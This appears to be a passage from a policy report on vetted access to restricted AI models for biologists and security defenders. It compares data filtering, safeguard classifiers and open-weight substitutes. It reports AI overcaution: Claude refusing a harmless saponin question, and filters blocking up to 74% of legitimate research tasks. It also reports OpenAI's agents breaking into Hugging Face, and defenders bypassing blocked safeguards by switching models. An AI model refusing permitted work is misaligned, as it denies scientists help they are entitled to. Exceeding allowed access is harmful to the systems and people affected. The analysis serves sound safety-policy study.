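Volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain widely used open-source software, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may lack the people and money to defend it properly. In June it listed maintainers of critical projects among its priorities for later Glasswing expansions. It has donated $4 million to open-source security organizations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits.

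$35 million would pay for about 73,000 jobs like the $480 one described above. But the fund is starting with a few large grants to organizations that help maintainers, so most volunteers will benefit only indirectly. Credits also don't pay volunteers for their time, and a maintainer may need a colleague more than another list of flaws.

Anthropic hopes to reach small hospitals and water companies through security firms, which can now apply to build Mythos into defensive products. A hospital that uses one of these products doesn't need to be vetted, but it still needs the money to buy it and somebody to install the patches. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts, so a hospital with an unusual problem can't ask Mythos about it directly.

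Independent biologists have fewer options than independent security researchers. In early September, Anthropic's life-science program was an invitation-only beta, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a report by IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science firms. Students and others outside the program could use Fable 5.1, but their virology, toxicology and molecular design requests went to the weaker Opus 5 if they were flagged as dual-use. A student with a textbook question would probably still get a useful answer, but someone designing a vaccine would lose more from the switch to a weaker model.

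Lifting the safeguards may matter more to these people than getting the strongest model. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 without safeguards to Mythos 5.2. Opus scored 82.6% to Mythos's 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target, and 81.3% to 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws. Giving more people a less restricted Opus would therefore bring much of the benefit, but also much of the risk.

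Public-health laboratories in poorer countries face several of these barriers at once. Even if a laboratory can apply from any country, it may have no compliance office, no budget for tokens and no one to supervise a dozen users. Its scientists may use personal email addresses, which reviewers treat as a warning sign. These conditions don't make the laboratory less trustworthy, but they make it harder for the laboratory to prove to a company in California that it can be trusted.

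### Academic and sponsored plans

OpenAI and Anthropic have several plans that reduce the price for scientists. They differ in whether they also give access to a restricted model.

| Plan | Who can apply | What they get | Restricted biology model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | Eligible academic laboratories | Sponsored GPT-Rosalind | Yes |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Teams in any country that build tools against biological threats | Sponsored GPT-Rosalind | Yes |
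| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at qualifying universities | Free ChatGPT | No |
| Anthropic, team plan for scientists | Principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions | Free or discounted Claude for a year | No |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No |

Anthropic's plan for scientists began with 10,000 seats, enough for about 1,000 laboratories if the average laboratory takes ten. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. Each laboratory can have only one plan and must provide a valid payment method. The payment requirement could be an obstacle for a public laboratory that buys everything through a ministry.

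The seats did not include access to restricted biology. When announcing them, Anthropic said biologists and chemists would still have to use its Opus models because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development questions. It was setting up a separate program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos. Anthropic's rules for AI for Science credits also require a biosecurity assessment of each application. A biologist could therefore pass a review of her project and receive $50,000 but still be unable to use the models that would help her most.

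Demand for OpenAI's general plan quickly exceeded supply. On July 29 the company promised free access for 100,000 researchers. By August 10 it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It held a lottery for the first 10,000 seats, about 15% of those requested.

OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November that the company would expand the plan to 200,000 researchers. It offered 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators, for a total of up to 150,000 people. OpenAI gives these grants to eligible researchers in the order they apply. This favors people who hear the news early and have a reliable internet connection, so a lottery would probably be fairer.

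The eligibility rules matter as much as the number of seats. OpenAI initially required applicants to work at a degree-granting university or college with a high level of research activity. That excludes staff at a national public-health laboratory, even if they are the first to identify an outbreak, because the laboratory awards no degrees. It also excludes a lone virologist studying a local disease at a small teaching university.

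OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, published on October 15, announces sponsored access to the specialist model. GPT-Rosalind was already available outside the United States by then, so an academic laboratory may no longer need an American address or a large budget, but it still has to qualify and apply as a laboratory. The biodefense program looks more suitable for a public-health laboratory outside a university, since it also accepts government-affiliated groups and nonprofits.

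### Local vetting and manual review

A regional body could help institutions that are little known abroad get access. Africa CDC, the African Union's public-health agency, can probably tell better than OpenAI whether a laboratory in Sierra Leone is real and who runs it. It could vouch for the laboratory to several AI companies at once, and it could approve laboratories before an outbreak, when there is time to check them.

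Companies would have to trust the regional body, and some might not. A government could also pressure the body to reject a scientist it disliked, so rejected applicants would need another way to apply. A regional approval wouldn't have helped in June, when the US order excluded every foreigner.

Reviewers can consider other evidence from people without the usual credentials. Anthropic's guide for security applicants mentions bug bounty profiles. A biologist might offer a published dataset, a reference from an approved laboratory and a video call. If 5,000 such people applied and each review cost £73, the estimate for following up on a flagged DNA order, the total would be £365,000, which a large AI company could easily pay.

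The supply of reviewers is a bigger constraint. Anthropic already has trouble reviewing Red Team Access applications on time, and biology applications need reviewers who understand both the science and local institutions. A company could start these applicants on a lower tier and widen their access after a few months of ordinary use. But harmless use doesn't prove that someone is honest, so this works better for intermediate tasks than for the most dangerous ones.

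### Whether unequal access is a fair price

The case for restricting access is partly that people can benefit from a model without having it. If a browser company uses Mythos to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where nobody has the model. Each additional organization with access also adds logins to steal and insiders to watch. It therefore makes sense to start with organizations whose software protects the most people. Anthropic described Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models became widely available.

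This argument is strongest when the restriction is short. In six months, Mythos went from about 50 chosen partners to an application process open to individuals, despite the interruption in June. Equal access does little for fairness if it makes everyone less safe. Poorer countries often have the weakest health systems, and they would also suffer if an early, careless release helped someone start a pandemic.

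But the benefits don't reach everyone. A bank in Lagos may run software that no Glasswing partner uses. Even when a partner fixes a shared flaw, attackers can study the update to find the flaw and then attack organizations that haven't installed it. Organizations with few technical staff are likely to be the slowest to install it. Glasswing's 200 partners are at most 0.2% of the organizations and individuals that Anthropic expected to need such capabilities.

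In biology, an approved laboratory abroad is a poor substitute for a local one. The people who first see an unfamiliar illness need to understand the virus that day, and their patients may be the only source of samples. New outbreaks often begin in places whose laboratories would struggle to pass vetting. If those laboratories have to wait for help from an approved one abroad, the virus has more time to spread.

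*Claude Mythos*, a critique from a little-known publisher, argues that Anthropic is allocating access among nations without an international mandate. It points out that none of the twelve partners Anthropic first named came from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The June expansion reportedly added India, but the press report named no countries in Africa or Latin America.

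A company is entitled to choose its customers, and no international body was ready to decide who should get access. The stronger concern is dependence on a service that can be cut off. In June, customers in allied countries lost both models within hours because of an order they could neither read nor appeal. A health ministry that builds its outbreak response around a hosted American model has to plan for another cutoff, perhaps by turning to an open-weight model.

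Unequal access seems reasonable in cybersecurity while companies are fixing software that everyone uses, provided the group with access keeps growing. It is harder to defend in biology, where a defender's location can matter more than the size of her institution. Companies could partly correct this by considering a laboratory's role in an outbreak as well as its paperwork, and by approving important laboratories in advance. For example, a laboratory that handles Lassa samples every year should be able to get approval before the next outbreak.

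## Whether vetted access answers the lost-knowledge objection

The lost-knowledge objection to hazard filtering combines several complaints. Filtering takes a tool away from specialists and from the many defenders who aren't specialists. It may also mean that help comes too late in an emergency and that fewer people learn enough to become experts. Vetted access addresses the specialists' complaint much better than the others.

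### Specialists and other defenders

A vaccine researcher who passes vetting and gets an unfiltered model should regain the help that filtering took away. So far this is mostly a plan. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs loosen safeguards on models that still have the knowledge, and nobody seems to have tested a model with restored knowledge on a specialist's daily work. But there is no obvious obstacle in principle, since a filtered model can learn the missing subject from the text its developer removed.

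Most defenders probably wouldn't get vetted access and would have to rely on the filtered model. A doctor in an emergency department may need to know about an unusual virus twice a year, and the person who runs a school's computers may encounter new malware about as often. Neither is likely to apply to a specialist program, and many of those who did apply would lack the right employer or paperwork.

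Their loss depends on how much the filter removes. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out all of medicine, asked their largest models common health questions and had another AI model grade the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were about a quarter as relevant and coherent as an unfiltered model's, and about a tenth as correct. No developer would sell a model like that, so this is a worst case. At the other extreme, the doctor would lose nothing from a filter limited to topics such as evading the screening of DNA orders. A broad virology filter falls somewhere in between.

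Marshall and colleagues cite a randomized trial that suggests another limit on the loss. Novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 language models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although so many people failed in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models help untrained people little with laboratory work, the public loses little protective ability in that work when the knowledge is filtered out. But the filter would then prevent fewer amateur attacks too, and models have improved greatly since the trial. The trial also didn't cover advice that needs no laboratory, such as which patients to isolate.

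### Emergencies

The best-documented emergency so far comes from cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from records of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. But the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

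Safeguards caused this problem, not filtering, so approval in advance might have solved it. Approval during the attack would probably have come too late. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which opened in October, covers this kind of work, but even its two-day target is slow for a team that needs answers within hours. SC Media reported that Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house, which a hosted restricted model can't do.

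A developer with only a filtered model can't supply the missing knowledge in an emergency, because retraining would take too long. If an unfiltered version already exists, the developer can switch a hospital or laboratory to it within minutes. It could give a known institution a few days of closely monitored access while reviewers finish their checks. An attacker might fake an emergency to get this temporary access, so it would suit malware analysis better than detailed work on a pandemic virus. Vetted access therefore helps most with emergencies that an organization has prepared for.

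### Future experts

People have to learn virology before they can show a reviewer their publications or permits. O'Brien guessed that a filtered model would stay useful up to about the first year of a PhD, and by then a student usually has a supervisor who can add her to an approved team. OpenAI's biology contract also allows supervised teaching, so a university could apply for a whole class.

The rules work less well for people who change fields late or study where no laboratory has approval. The problem is bigger in cybersecurity, because many people enter the field by practicing on their own before they get a job. They would still have textbooks, courses and practice systems, so a filter would slow them down more than shut them out. Nobody has measured the effect, and a shortage of experts would take years to appear.

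### How much protective value vetted access keeps

A rough way to combine these groups is to estimate how much of the lost protection each could have provided, and how many of its members get the restricted model:

protective value kept = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

Here wᵢ is group i's share of the protective value that filtering removed, and aᵢ is the fraction of the group that the program admits. A group's share counts the protection its members could produce for anyone, so a vaccine researcher's contribution includes protection for people who never use the model.

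The table works through an invented case.

| Group | Share of the lost value | Fraction admitted | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Other professionals | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| General public | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

The program admits four out of five specialists but recovers only 40% of the lost value. Admitting every specialist would raise that to only 48%. Admitting 60% of the other professionals instead of 20%, with specialist admissions unchanged, would raise it from 40% to 56%, but the company would have to check many more people, most of whom have weaker credentials.

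The formula assumes that value is spread evenly within each group. If a few large laboratories do most of the important work and all of them are admitted, the true figure is higher. The formula also assumes that admitted users recover everything the filter removed and that others recover nothing. The 40% is a share of the protective value the filter removed from the model, not of its total protective value. If the filter removed 5% of that total, vetted access would reduce the loss to 3%.

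The shares probably differ a lot between subjects. Work with dangerous pathogens needs laboratories, equipment and training, so relatively few people can use the most sensitive knowledge to protect others, though millions can use a vaccine they develop. In cybersecurity, every hospital, school and small company has to protect its own systems, and ordinary programmers introduce and repair most of the flaws. A browser company can protect millions of people with one update, but somebody still has to secure each organization's own machines and settings.

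Suppose specialists hold 75% of the value in biology, other professionals 20% and the public 5%. With the same admission rates, vetted access keeps 64% of that value. If the shares in cybersecurity are 20%, 50% and 30%, it keeps only 26%. These figures are also invented. A wider biology filter would reduce the difference between the two fields, because doctors, nurses and students would lose more.

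### Jerry Wei's critique of filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, questions whether filtering is worth doing. In a post on X, he explained why the company had decided not to use it to protect against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that a model without the knowledge would be safer if it were jailbroken or stolen. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to such weapons, the model's abilities in the area changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that scientists would find the model much less useful.

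He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more research for themselves. A filtered model can search for papers, read them and use what it finds. Anthropic had tried to filter this material as well, but Wei said the filtering didn't give enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

In the online discussion that followed, a commenter made the point about search more strongly, arguing that even with a perfect filter, the developer would still need safeguards to stop the model from looking up and using dangerous information. If those safeguards worked, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

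O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use hazardous information they are given, so the premise is sound. But the conclusion follows only if the safeguards almost never fail. Suppose classifiers miss 2% of dangerous requests, and the filtered model answers half of those too poorly to be useful. Then 1% of dangerous requests succeed instead of 2%, so the filter halves the remaining risk. This benefit shrinks as models get better at using the information they find.

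Rathi and Radford also reply that a model without the background knowledge has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives a classifier much more text to examine than a short answer from memory. They expect this to make jailbreaks considerably harder. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it.

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence. Wei hadn't said how carefully Anthropic built the filter, whether it had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones, or how much related knowledge the model lost. O'Brien also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing them with extra general biology text undid most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

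An earlier Anthropic experiment had seemed more positive. Chen and colleagues reported in August 2025 that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, without harming its useful abilities. The two accounts may be compatible, because a one-third cut leaves most of the dangerous ability in place.

The branching recipe was part of O'Brien's answer to Wei. Wei counted harm to scientists as a drawback of broad filtering, and a restricted model would give them back some of what they lost. By the measure above, how much would depend on how many of the affected scientists were given access. People outside the program would also lose more under broad filtering, so vetted access weakens Wei's objection but doesn't remove it.

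O'Brien's other main reply is that open-weight models can't rely on classifiers, so most of their protection has to come from filtering their training data. Search is a problem for these models too, since no company can see what a downloaded model looks up. But an attacker still has to find the right documents, and some practical knowledge may not be written down anywhere.

If a filtered model can use search to find and apply whatever an attacker needs, it can do much the same for a vaccine researcher, so she loses less than the lost-knowledge objection implies. A narrow filter may therefore do little good or harm, while a broad one does more of both. The case for vetted access is strongest when the filter is broad, because specialists then have the most to recover.

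### Open-weight models as substitutes

A restriction on one company's model matters less if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of six models that could search for papers and read them. The test question was about saponin, a soap-like compound used in diagnosing infections. Saponin bursts the human cells in a patient's sample so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to detect. The researchers asked how saponin bursts the cells and why the method works best with a lot of salt.

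Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert in the technique, graded them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at their highest effort setting, compared with 75% for Opus 5 one setting lower. At that lower setting, the open models scored between 60% and 75%, roughly matching Opus 5. They were also much cheaper, with DeepSeek's best answer costing 5 cents and Opus 5's costing $2.15.

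The test used one prompt and one grader, and Constantinides and Quick present it as one example. The question was harmless, so the refusal was a mistake. The test is good evidence that a researcher whom Claude turns away can sometimes get an equally good answer elsewhere for pennies, but it provides little evidence about how well open models handle dangerous virology.

Open models answer many dangerous questions, though not necessarily well. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio concluded that the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. Marshall and colleagues add that an attacker can collect answers from several models, using each where its restrictions are weakest.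 They want developers to adopt a common minimum standard.

Several groups have estimated how far behind the open models are:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026.
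- In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. The gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

If the difference between public and private tests persists, the shorter estimates may overstate open models' abilities. None of these figures directly measures knowledge of hazardous biology. A developer might also filter an open model, as Moonshot did for cyberattacks, which could widen the gap in that subject.

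For defenders, an open model that is a few months old can replace much of what a filter takes away, as it did for Hugging Face. Some defenders can't use one because they lack the computers to run it privately or their employer forbids Chinese models. Ergo's lag matters most to the second group. Vetted access can help both groups if they are approved, and it gives them a newer model than attackers can download.

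Restricting a model mostly delays attackers. The delay helps more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a few months can be enough to repair widely used software.

### Three policies compared

A developer can offer only a filtered model, or offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted users. It can instead keep a single unfiltered model and loosen the safeguards for vetted users, as the current cybersecurity programs do.

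How much the public loses with one full model depends on how often the safeguards refuse honest requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on 61 research tasks based on published biology. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. One task was to design small proteins that attach to a cobra toxin, much as scientists do when developing antivenoms.

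The researchers also set 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that could be identified as a toxin only from the attached file. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the legitimate tasks. The safeguards seemed to react to words like "pathogen" and rarely to the underlying biology. Most refusals came from filters that the companies run outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. A company could lift most of these blocks for an approved laboratory without retraining the model, though the model might then refuse some of the requests itself.

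SecureBio found far fewer unnecessary refusals than Wintermute and colleagues did. Almost every model answered almost all of SecureBio's 144 harmless prompts, and the most cautious model answered 75%. The results probably differ because SecureBio asked about benign biology and widely known facts, while Wintermute and colleagues set the kind of work professionals do. Strict safeguards therefore seem to hinder ordinary users little but working scientists much more, who are the people a trusted access program can help.

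These refusal rates allow a rough estimate of the coverage measure. In the 40% case above, people outside the program hold the other 60% of the value. If safeguards refuse 74% of their useful requests, one full model keeps 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.26, or about 56% of the value. If safeguards refuse only 7%, it keeps about 96%. The share kept is probably lower for the most dangerous subjects, where a developer would set the safeguards to refuse more.

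| | Filtering alone | Filtering plus vetted access | One model, two levels of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost value kept, in the invented case | 0% | 40% | 56% to 96% |
| Approved specialists | Lack the knowledge | Get it back | Never lose it |
| Other defenders | Lack the knowledge | Lack the knowledge | Get whatever the safeguards allow |
| Emergencies | No quick remedy | Developer can switch users to the restricted model | Developer can loosen the safeguards |
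| Jailbreak of the public model | Yields little | Yields little | Can yield nearly everything |
| Theft of the public model's weights | Thief has to restore the knowledge | Thief has to restore the knowledge | Thief gets everything |
| Correcting an overly broad restriction | Retrain the model | Retrain the public model; approved users can continue | Adjust a classifier |
| Main extra cost | The filter | A second model and vetting | Classifiers and vetting |

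Filtering alone is cheaper than filtering plus vetted access and leaves no unfiltered model to steal, but it has few other advantages. Those two may be reason enough for a small developer with few scientific customers to choose it. A large company that filters broadly without offering vetted access would give up a great deal of specialist work to avoid a cost it could probably afford.

The choice between the other two policies depends mainly on how far the developer trusts its safeguards. One full model serves defenders better in almost every way, and it is probably the right choice for hosted models in cybersecurity, where people outside an access program do so much of the defending. For the small part of biology that could help cause a pandemic, one successful jailbreak could do more harm than the loss of all the answers filtering would deny to honest users. Filtering plus vetted access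 seems better there, provided the filter removes enough to make a difference.

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone outside the company knowing why, whereas the knowledge missing from a filtered model doesn't depend on a setting that the company might change. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts while still answering the harmless ones, but GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts.
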